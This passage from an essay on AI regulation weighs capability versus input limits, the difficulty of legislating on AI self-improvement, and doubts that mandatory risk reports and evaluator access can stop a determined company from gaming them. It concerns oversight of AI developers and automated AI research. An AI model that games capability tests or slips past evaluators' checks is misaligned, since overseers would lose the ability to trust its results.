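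The objection is right about goals, and it also applies to some choices that look technical. Amodei's June plan covers four risks, which do not include biased decisions or job losses. There are good reasons to start with the deadliest risks, but doing so is a judgement about what matters most, and engineers have no special authority to make it.

Even if voters want AI to advance more slowly and Congress agrees, somebody still has to decide what to measure. The SAFE AI Act would allow limits either on the growth of models' capabilities or on the inputs that companies use to build them. Inspectors could check inputs by counting chips and reading electricity bills, but a company might find a way to make much better models with the same equipment. Limiting capabilities avoids that problem but requires tests that companies cannot game.

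Limits on AI self-improvement are even harder to write into law. Claude already writes most of Anthropic's code, so a law that banned AI from helping to build AI would stop ordinary work. A law that banned only fully automated research might not apply to anything until it was too late. To draw a line between the two, lawmakers would need to know what engineers at these companies do day to day.

In thezvi, Mowshowitz supports mandatory risk reports but doubts that anyone could specify one that a determined company would find hard to game. He also says that Anthropic and OpenAI, to protect trade secrets, are not giving evaluators the full employee-like access the companies promised. If he is right, a voter who heard only that evaluators now work inside AI companies would overestimate how much outsiders can see.

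Beliefs about how fast AI will progress also affect choices that seem to be about values. Two people who care equally about safety might disagree about whether a law can wait 18 months to take effect. In LEAP's spring survey, the public's median forecast for when AI would handle day-long software tasks was nine years later than the superforecasters'. Accepting the delay can be reasonable for someone who believes the public's date, but probably not for someone who believes the superforecasters'.
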